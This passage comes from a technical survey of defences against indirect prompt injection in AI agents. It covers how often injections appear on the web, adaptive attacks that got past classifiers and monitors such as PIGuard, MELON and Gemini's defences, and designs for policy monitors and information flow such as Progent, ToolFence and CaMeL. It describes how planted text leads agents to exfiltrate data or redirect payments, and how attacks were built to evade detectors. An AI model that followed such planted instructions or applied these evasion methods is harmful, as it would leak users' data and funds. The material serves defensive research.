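The figure of 100 in 100,000 is an assumption, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) have measured the rate for public web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

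At that rate, an agent that read a million pages would encounter eight injections. The same detector would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,300 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean page in 130,000.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search would miss injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out private material such as email. A company whose staff are targets may receive far more than eight per million. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, only about 7% of the alarms would be real. Many of the injections they found were not attacks on users. Site owners planted some of them to stop AI companies from copying their pages or to expose automated visitors.

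Current benchmarks are too small to show whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough for this. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 clean AgentDojo results, but a detector that wrongly flags nearly 1% of clean results would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. To show with similar confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean item in 130,000, a tester would need about 390,000 clean items with no false alarms.

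The phrase search used in the web survey came much closer to that standard. It matched 20,350 pages in the archive, and nearly half contained a real injection. The false matches, which included tutorials and articles about prompt injection, were about nine pages per million. A narrow detector can therefore raise alarms worth reading, but it will miss any attack that avoids the listed phrases.

### Repeated attempts

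Missed attacks accumulate in a different way. If each attempt has a probability s of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s), an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. An attacker who doesn't care which company's files they get can spread those attempts across a hundred companies.

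Real attempts are not independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score, so resending a message gains nothing. If the detector recognises everything in a certain style, a hundred variations in that style may all fail. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The text must also persuade the agent after it passes the detector, so each attempt's chance of success is lower than s.

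An operator can reduce s by lowering the detector's threshold, but this produces more false alarms. That is difficult to accept when nearly all the alarms are already false.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Narisetty and colleagues cite these tests in arguing for checks on authority. The twelve included the three small classifiers described above, DataSentinel, MELON and Google's commercial filter Model Armor, as well as defences that change the prompt or train the model. Some attacks came from automated search, in which a language model proposed text and revised it based on the results. Others came from a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

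Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows results for automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The utility figures cover all of AgentDojo's user tasks.

| Defence | Utility | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
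| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

Three of the four classifiers let through at least 90% of attacks. PIGuard did better, but the agent using it completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still catch more attacks than the others if operators tuned it to an acceptable false alarm rate. Liu's later results support this doubt. When its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught very few of the AgentDojo attacks, even though they were static.

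By contrast, PromptGuard barely interfered with the agent's work, but it also barely reduced the success of even the static attack. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's finding that Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of AgentDojo injections. Liu chose each detector's threshold using the test data, which favours the detectors and may explain some of the difference.

Automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, even when the attacker did not know how the defence worked. The success rate was 95% when the attacker knew the design. The successful attacks triggered the harmful call when the user's request was present but not in MELON's second run, which omits the request, and MELON relies on this not happening. DataSentinel failed for a similar reason. The attacks redirected the model to the attacker's task but still let it complete the secret task that DataSentinel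 checks, and they evaded detection in every case.

The classifiers failed because the successful injections often looked like ordinary business context. They did not appear harmful or openly instruct the agent to abandon the user's task. A classifier sensitive enough to catch them would also flag many genuine notes about company procedure.

Human participants, as a group, found a successful attack in every scenario they attempted, including 29 that were also given to automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 500 attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

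These attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack. The automated search received the classifiers' confidence scores, which it could use to measure its progress. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Even so, where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed fewer than fifty queries.

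*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attack succeeded, does not know which defence is in place or what the user has requested, and can try only a small number of new texts. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack in the standard benchmark, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. That is well below the rates in the earlier study, though that study used different models and cases.

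The detectors did not always make the agent safer. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, automated search succeeded in 75% of cases both with no defence and with PromptGuard, although PIGuard reduced this to 49%. The study left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks would fail against them by design. It therefore does not compare detectors with monitors.

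### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive tests that Google DeepMind ran while developing Gemini. In the test scenario, a user asks for a summary of a calendar event. An attacker has planted text in the event to make the model write the user's passport number into the calendar, where the attacker can read it. Without a defence, the strongest attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded every time.

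The researchers tested eight defences, four of which were detectors. They first used attacks developed against the undefended model, then developed new attacks against each defence. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each round.

| Detector | What it examines | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How unusual the retrieved text is as language | 99.8% | 75.0% |
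| Self-reflection | Retrieved text and response, judged by the same model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Retrieved text and response, judged by another model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | The user's request and the response only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two detectors appear to do better against adapted attacks. Shi and colleagues at Google suspect that these defences gave the automated search little useful feedback, so it settled for weaker attacks than it had found against the undefended model. An attacker can use either kind of attack, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide. The retrieved data classifier also raised many false alarms in earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, flagging 31% of harmless emails with one version of the model and 82% with another. The researchers attributed this partly to the test emails, which were spam and probably resembled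 the harmful content the classifier had learned to recognise.

The user instruction classifier was the only one of the four that remained effective in both rounds. It checks whether the proposed tool call makes sense given the user's request, without receiving the retrieved text, much like the check in Claude Code that excludes tool results. Google classes it as a detector, but it also partly checks whether the user authorised the call. Its task here was easy, since a request for a summary gives no reason to edit the calendar. If the user had asked the model to forward work emails to another account, a call that forwarded them to the attacker might have looked plausible. The researchers did not measure how often this classifier blocks legitimate calls.

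They also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, and the results show that a static test can mislead. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But the best new attack developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar cases. Adding a written warning after the retrieved text reduced this to 6.2%, though the researchers caution that the warning may be too well suited to such a simple scenario.

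### Combining several detectors

Several detectors that rely on different signals might be harder to fool together than one alone. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source tool, prompt-shield, that tries this. It starts with a list of text patterns and adds other detectors, including one that uses a method for comparing genetic sequences to find reworded versions of known attacks and another that looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a document.

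On three outside collections of attacks, the pattern list alone caught 64%, 55% and 85%. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect ones. The sequence-comparison detector caught 19 of 20 reworded attacks at first, but none after Munirathinam adapted them to evade it. The writing-style detector likewise went from catching every attack in a small test to catching none. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks that had defeated the writing-style detector.

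This last result is encouraging but limited, because those 20 attacks targeted only the writing-style detector. A real attacker would adapt to the whole set of detectors. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. No results for adaptive attacks are available yet for Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, the strongest of the newer classifiers. Liu tested them only with static attacks and expects that an attacker who targets a specific detector would lower its detection rate.

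### What speaks for detectors

Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence. A team can add one without changing its agent, retraining a model, writing a policy or working out what an open-ended request permits. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 also has only about a hundredth as many parameters as the general-purpose models that Liu tried as judges.

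Detectors can also stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be the most common kind. In the web survey, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% of them directly told the model to abandon its task. Most were old and static. About two-thirds of the pages with archived copies had already contained an injection a year earlier. A simple filter could block nearly all of them. However, Khodayari and colleagues found these injections by searching for direct instructions like these, so their sample would contain few subtle ones.

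Many of these crude injections also fail without a detector. The same researchers gave 13 models web pages containing 100 of them and asked for a summary. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and commercial closed models in 0.6%. A filter for known phrases therefore adds the most protection for weaker models. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still obeyed it. A separate detector that deletes the text or stops the task would have prevented this.

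A detector can warn the operator of an attack and identify the document responsible, so the operator can block the sender or look for the same text elsewhere. When a monitor refuses a call, the operator may not be able to tell from the refusal alone whether the cause was an attack or a mistake by the model. But warnings are useful only if false alarms are rare, which favours narrow detectors over sensitive ones.

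The strongest argument for detectors is that they could prevent harms that involve no tool call, such as the misleading ranking of suppliers in the AIRGuard test. The web survey found 1,521 injections that tried to improve someone's reputation, for instance by demanding a favourable review, and only 13 that tried to extract data. An agent that obeys a reputation injection may only write a biased answer, but a detector could remove the instruction before the agent reads it.

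How well detection works depends heavily on the detector. For BIPIA attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, Liu found that Sheltron, a small 2026 classifier, caught 87%, while a general-purpose model acting as judge caught 1%, possibly because it was asked only about actions. Planted text can also mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. For example, a supplier's document that gives false prices contains no injected instruction for a detector to find.

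## How does a monitor decide whether to allow a tool call?

A monitor checks each proposed call against a policy, which is a set of rules for what the agent may do. The check can be a few lines of ordinary code. Writing rules that fit the task is harder, and so is making sure that the values the monitor checks mean what they appear to mean.

### One check from start to finish

Systems differ in detail, but most checks follow roughly this order:

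1. The monitor intercepts the call before the harness runs it.
2. It translates the call into a standard form: what kind of action this is, what it acts on and what effect it will have.
3. It looks up what the current task authorises for that kind of action.
4. It tests the call's arguments against the conditions in those rules.
5. It allows the call, refuses it, or escalates it to someone who can decide.
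6. It records the call and the decision in a log.

The monitor can only check calls that pass through it. Developers can build Progent, a system described below, into the agent as a library, or users can run it as a separate program between the agent and its tool servers. The separate program requires no change to the agent's code, but it never receives calls to tools built into the agent.

The standard form matters because several tools can have the same effect. An agent could leak the quarterly report by emailing it, posting it in a chat channel or sharing the file with an outside account. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sorts tools into classes such as reading, creating, deleting and exporting, so that one rule about exporting can cover all three routes. The operator has to assign these classes rather than rely on a third-party tool's description,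 which an attacker may have written.

Zhu and Wang's monitor also has more than three possible outcomes. It can deny a call, ask the user to clarify, save the action as a draft, calculate its impact before going further, ask for confirmation, or execute it. A draft is useful when the request seems to justify an action, such as a deletion, but a mistake would be serious.

The log lets an operator reconstruct why the monitor allowed a call. *OpenClaw PRISM*, a 2026 paper by Li on a security plug-in for the agent framework OpenClaw, describes a log in which each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. If anyone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next entry, and a later check will reveal the change.

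### A policy for the quarterly report

Here is a short policy for the request to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, followed by the check that applies it:

```
POLICY
  allow   search_files
  allow   open_file
  allow   send_email   if the only recipient is alice@example.com
                       and this rule has not been used before
  ask     send_email   if every recipient is at example.com
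  refuse  everything else

CHECK(call)
  if call.tool is send_email:
      recipients = normalise(call.to + call.cc + call.bcc)
  decision = first rule in POLICY that matches the call
  write the call and the decision to the log
  return decision
```

When the agent proposes the email to Alice, the monitor collects the recipients and finds one address, which matches the first email rule. The agent has not used that rule yet, so the monitor allows the call. The agent then proposes the email to the outside address, which is neither Alice's nor at example.com. Neither email rule matches, so the monitor refuses. It would also refuse an email addressed to Alice with the attacker in the blind-copy field, because it checks all three recipient fields together. It would ask the user to decide on a second email to Alice or one to a colleague.

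The user wrote "Alice", not an email address, so whoever wrote the policy must have looked the address up somewhere, such as a company directory that outsiders cannot edit. If the address had come from a document in the search results, an attacker could have supplied it.

The policy also does not restrict which file the agent attaches. It can't specify the right file in advance because nobody knows the file's identifier until the search returns it, so restricting the attachment requires a rule about where the identifier came from.

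### From a list of tools to permission for one task

The weakest useful policy is a list of tools the agent may use. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, worked out how far such a list could go on AgentDojo by comparing the tools each user task needs with the tools each attack needs. In 524 of the 629 cases, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. A perfect list for each task would stop all of these. In another 85 cases the attack uses only tools the task already requires, and changes an argument such as the recipient. No list of tools can stop those. They make up 42 of the 144 banking cases, where the user often wants to pay one person and the attacker wants to be paid instead. (The remaining 20 cases have no harmful tool call to compare.)

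The quarterly-report attack is one of the 85, because the agent needs the email tool for Alice. A list is even weaker if it stays the same for every task, since a general office assistant will need nearly all its tools at some point.

Conditions on a tool call's arguments are stronger. A company might let its agents email only colleagues, or make payments only below a certain amount. The email rule would stop the email to the outside address. But it would let an attacker who controls a colleague's account receive the report, and it would block a legitimate email to a customer. Rules that apply to every task have to permit the actions that any of those tasks needs.

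A permission for one task can be much narrower. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete record 123. The agent receives permission to delete only that record, so a call to delete record 124 fails even though the agent's account has the right to delete both. The permission also expires, which keeps it from carrying over to an unrelated request.

Even this allows some harmful calls. An agent with permission to pay a supplier £100 might pay it ten times. A budget, or limit on the number of uses, prevents the repetition, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that it doesn't restrict which calls are made. If the policy allowed one email to anyone in the company, planted text could make the agent write to the attacker's accomplice first, which would use up the budget and cause the monitor to refuse the email to Alice. A budget therefore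 works best when the target is also fixed.

### Two spellings of the same thing

The monitor has to convert values such as email addresses and file paths to a standard form before comparing them, because a condition compares text, while a tool acts on whatever the text refers to. For example, "ALICE@Example.com" and "Alice Smith <alice@example.com>" will normally reach the same mailbox. The path /reports/../payroll/salaries.xlsx begins with the reports folder, but the two dots lead back out of it, so the file is in payroll.

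If the monitor doesn't recognise different spellings of the same address or folder, a policy that lists permitted addresses will block a legitimate email when Alice's address is spelled unexpectedly, while a policy that lists forbidden folders will allow access to one of them under an unexpected spelling. This is another reason to prefer lists of what is permitted.

Lists of permitted values can also fail if the comparison is careless. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give a sample rule meant to restrict email to addresses at work.com. As written, it accepts any recipient that contains "@work.com", including an address at a longer domain that starts with "work.com". They acknowledge that such text patterns are hard to get right and suggest simpler conditions, such as "starts with" or "equals".

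File systems and command lines complicate the decision further. PRISM converts paths to a standard form but does not follow symbolic links, which are file names that point to another file. A link in a permitted folder could therefore lead to a protected one. Shell commands are harder to check because there are so many ways to write the same command. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that removes redundant quotation marks and expands simple variables before it applies its rules. If a command still appears heavily disguised, the monitor asks the user to decide.

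Normalisation can also wrongly treat different values as the same. Some mail services ignore dots before the @ sign, while others treat addresses with and without them as different people's mailboxes. A monitor that always removed the dots might mistake a stranger's address for Alice's. It needs to interpret each value exactly as the tool will, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give the tool the normalised value instead of the original.

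### Progent

Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) expresses policies as symbolic rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. The rule also specifies whether to respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

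When a call arrives, Progent collects the rules for that tool, checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none do, it blocks the call. This step uses no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

However, a language model writes the rules. It drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted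 instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may propose permission to send email if this instruction misleads it.

Progent handles these proposals by asking whether they widen the agent's permissions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. Any other change is an *expansion*. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would not. If there are none, Progent applies the change automatically. If there are some, the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

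A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*. It holds even when planted text has fully compromised the model that writes the rules. But the solver cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. In the to-do list example, permission to post to Slack and to email a stranger are both expansions, and the approver must recognise that only the Slack permission serves the user's request.

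On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and rule-writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. Shi and colleagues had every expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, with no contribution from monotonic confinement or a careful user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero, although the experiment assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious address. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

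Some choices in the set-up favoured Progent. Shi and colleagues wrote a general rule by hand that allowed harmless read-only tools, and they left out two attacks in the travel suite that only steer the agent towards a different hotel. They consider these attacks unrealistic because an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it directly, without prompt injection.

Progent's developers also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, one of which used automated search. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, with every policy expansion still approved automatically. These were the developers' own tests, but *Bounded Agents* (2026), by a different team, recorded no successful attacks on Progent in its AgentDojo runs.

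### ToolFence

Li and colleagues designed ToolFence mainly for attacks that keep an allowed tool and change a sensitive argument. In their main example, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and planted text makes the agent propose the same payment to someone else. Before the agent starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and a trusted list of tools produces a typed permission along these lines:

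```
tool        send_money
effect      financial
recipient   must equal "BillPay"   (from the user's request)
amount      must equal 100         (from the user's request)
uses        1
```

A permission can treat each argument in one of three ways. It can fix the exact value, as here. It can require the value to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output, for example when a user asks the agent to pay the amount on a named bill. Or it can leave the value free if the argument carries no authority, like the wording of a payment note. The program that runs the monitor takes the "effect" label from its own list, so the model cannot label a payment as a harmless action.

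ToolFence represents the state of the task as a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can happen only when the right tokens are in place, and uses them up when it does. Each token stands for a permission and its remaining budget. The monitor stores tool results separately as evidence, which can supply a value that a permission requires but can never create a token. The attacker's account number may therefore be in the system's records without the agent being allowed to send money to it.

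The monitor reserves one use of the permission before it runs the payment. It uses up that reservation if the payment succeeds and restores the use if the payment definitely failed. If the outcome is unclear, perhaps because the connection dropped, the use stays reserved so that a retry cannot pay BillPay twice.

If the initial permissions omit a step that the task needs, ToolFence refuses the call and sends a request for a new permission to a second language model. This model sees the user's request and a description of the missing permission, including the source each sensitive argument must come from. If the second model approves the request, the agent proposes the call again and the monitor checks it as usual. ToolFence can reuse the general form of an approved permission in later sessions, without the specific values, so fewer reviews are needed.

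Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives the results with Qwen3-max as the agent. Utility here is measured without attacks.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, ToolFence | Utility, no defence | Utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
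| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Across these benchmarks and three other models, ToolFence had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations that the researchers could complete. On AgentDojo, two other defences also stopped every attack. None of the attacks were adapted to ToolFence, so the table does not show how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it. The AgentLAB attacks came from an automated search, but that search was run against a different model and without ToolFence in place.

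The results are weakest on AgentLAB, where attacks spread their instructions over several search results, emails and calendar entries so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. According to Li and colleagues, the model that reviews new permissions can then approve one that is too broad.

On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which tracks the source of every value, averaged 81.7 seconds. PromptArmor, the detector that uses a language model to remove planted instructions, averaged 9.5 seconds.

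Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using ASB with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without its checks on sensitive arguments. When ToolFence could not grant new permissions, security hardly changed, but the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3% with the full system and lower than with no defence.

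They then replaced the rules with a language model that judged every call against the user's request. Attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time, not much more often than with the full system, but the agent took twice as long. On this test, the symbolic rules mainly saved time. The rules may matter more for security against an adaptive attacker, who could try to influence the model through a call's arguments but could not make a program treat two different account numbers as equal.

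A separate experiment used 285 unauthorised calls to measure how much each type of limit adds. The monitor accepted 89% of them when a permission named only the tool, 81% when the permission also specified the source of each value, 41% when it also specified the stage of the task, and 2% when it also included a budget. The last two drops are steep partly because Li and colleagues had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier call. The five calls that still got through all came from one task. The user's own request in that task gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so a monitor that trusts the request has no basis for refusing the payment.

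### Rules that developers write in advance

Both systems rely on a language model to write most of their rules. Developers could write all the rules by hand instead, which would remove one possible source of error. When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on ASB, rules written by a language model reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and rules written by people reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A developer who already knows which tools to trust can exclude the others, but a model that has only the descriptions may not be able to.

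But a developer cannot foresee every request. Tsai and Bagdasarian demonstrated the problem with an agent that managed files and email on a Linux computer. They gave it 20 tasks and compared fixed policies with Conseca, their system for writing a new policy for each task. One test email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Forwarding them was appropriate if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user only wanted the inbox sorted.

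| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The strict fixed policy was useless because it blocked changes, and every task required one. The loose one allowed the forwarding in every context. Conseca completed about as many tasks as the loose policy and allowed forwarding only where the user had asked for it. The test was small, with tasks the researchers made up and a single planted email, so it illustrates the weakness of fixed rules better than it measures how well Conseca works.

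Fixed rules still work well for things that no task should ever involve. ClawGuard's base rules, for example, block access to the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. Task-specific rules can add restrictions but can't override the base rules. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add permanent rules, which are ranked by priority.

### Rules that a model writes before the agent reads anything

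Conseca generates its policy after the user makes a request and before the agent acts. The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted information included the user's name, the date, the names of files and folders, and the email addresses in the system, but not the contents of any file or message. The model writes a condition for each tool, with a plain-language reason that a person can check, and ordinary code then enforces the conditions.

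The model can write better rules when it has more trusted information. If it is given the addresses of the user's team, it can permit email to only those people instead of the entire company. But each addition gives an attacker another possible place to put an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address is long enough to contain one, and they leave developers to decide which addresses are safe to include.

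Zhao and colleagues take a similar approach in ClawGuard, except that the user can read and edit the rules before they take effect. The rules cover network destinations, file paths and commands. In one example, a user asks the agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The resulting policy permits one website, one folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, and it forbids shell commands. A call that matches neither list goes to the user, and ClawGuard blocks it if the user does not reply in time.

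With every such request denied, agents kept an average of 87.4% of their original performance on web, operating-system and programming tasks. When the user could approve up to three requests per task, this rose to 95.1%. Zhao and colleagues ran their security tests with all requests denied, so their security results correspond to the 87.4% figure. Under the same condition, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its performance and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%, probably because GPT-5.4, the stronger model, wrote more precise rules.

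ClawGuard had little room to improve security on AgentDojo, because attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time without it. The gains were larger on SkillInject, which hides instructions in *skills*, files that teach an agent how to do a certain kind of job. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks that failed there from 57% to 87%. Some of this improvement came from detection, since ClawGuard also has a language model read each new skill and reject it if it appears harmful.

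A model that sees only trusted text can still misread the request. Zhu and Wang's system limits the effect of such errors. It converts the request into a short-lived "intent certificate", which lists the permitted types of action, the targets and the limits. The certificate can only remove permissions that the agent's account already has, so even a wrong certificate never gives the agent more than the operator allowed. How well it confines the agent to what the user wanted depends on its accuracy. In trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system accepted unsafe actions as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. Zhu and Wang conclude that imprecise certificates are the main remaining obstacle.

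### Rules that change as the agent reads

In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to send the report to the project lead, who is named only in a planning document. A developer writing rules in advance cannot know who that is. A model that sees only the request cannot know either, so it has to permit email to a whole group of people or to nobody. Tsai and Bagdasarian list this as a fundamental limitation of Conseca, giving the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

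A fixed policy is too coarse for varied tasks, so the alternative is to let the model update the rules after it reads the planning document. But if an attacker has edited that document, the model may add the attacker's address to the policy, and the monitor will then allow the agent to send the report there. A policy that depends on untrusted content therefore lets an attacker influence the monitor, which was supposed to be out of reach.

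Progent and ToolFence both try to limit this influence. In Progent, the model that decides whether an update is needed sees only the tool call, not its result, but the model that drafts the update does see the result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that this still relies on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that a planted instruction could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver flags expansions, but that addresses the objection only if somebody examines them. Progent's main test approved them automatically, so the objection still applies there. If they were refused automatically instead, the agent could never email the project lead unless the first policy already covered that person.

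ToolFence narrows what the reviewing model has to decide. For example, the model might approve one email to the recipient identified in a named field of the planning document, without judging a particular address. This makes it harder for text planted elsewhere to substitute another recipient, but it does not help if the attacker controls that field.

Sending these decisions to the user avoids relying on a model, but the user may know no better than the model whether the document is genuine, and may approve without looking. AgentDojo barely tests this part of the design. Progent's first policy, without updates, already reduced the attack success rate there from 39.9% to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the clearly stated goals in many of the benchmark's requests.

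## How can a monitor use the source of each value?

Two tool calls with identical arguments can differ in authority. Suppose the user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to an outside accountant. The monitor should allow the email if the user typed the accountant's address, and refuse it if the address appeared only on a web page. When nobody can list the permitted addresses in advance, as with the project lead, the monitor needs a rule about which sources an address may come from, and a record of the source of every value the agent handles.

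Progent keeps no such record. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding one, but they point out that a monitor that sees only the tools' inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned a sentence in a document into the argument of a call. Most designs therefore change the agent as well as the monitor. They draw on *information-flow control*, a technique from the 1970s that labels each piece of data and carries the labels along as a program computes.

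### Labels for trust and secrecy

The *integrity* part of a label records whether the data is trusted, meaning that it comes from a source an attacker cannot write to. The *confidentiality* part records who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label in both respects. If x and y produce z, then:

integrity(z) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

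readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels like these in FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft. They describe two checks for a monitor to make at a tool call:

- A call with serious consequences may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are all trusted.
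- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

A policy can relax the integrity check for particular arguments. For example, an email's recipient usually has to come from a trusted source, while its body may contain text from the web.

### The quarterly report with labels

Suppose Alice's address comes from a staff directory that outsiders cannot edit, and the file store lets the user, Alice and Ben open the report. The values in the example then have these labels:

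| Step | Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | trusted | anyone |
| 2 | The report's file identifier | untrusted | user, Alice, Ben |
| 3 | The report and the planted sentence | untrusted | user, Alice, Ben |
| 4 | Alice's address, from the directory | trusted | anyone |
| 5 | The outside address, from the document | untrusted | user, Alice, Ben |

At step 4, the monitor allows the email because the recipient is trusted and Alice may read the attachment. The email at step 5 fails both checks because its recipient came from an untrusted document and may not read the report. The confidentiality check also covers a case that a rule about recipients misses. If planted text led the agent to attach the payroll file to Alice's email, the monitor would block the email unless Alice was allowed to read that file.

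However, the table applies only if the monitor knows where the address at step 4 came from. In an ordinary agent, any text in the prompt could have influenced that call, so a cautious monitor gives the call the combined label of the whole prompt. It then refuses the email to Alice as well, as it would under Biba's integrity rule. Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent with checks like these. Without any attack, the checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack.

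Labels are therefore useful only if the designer keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or at least works out which text influenced which tool call.

### CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. One plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who extended the system, describe how it works:

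1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no tool results at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it passes the text to the second, quarantined model, which can only return a value such as a name or an address.
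4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and passes them on to anything computed from it.
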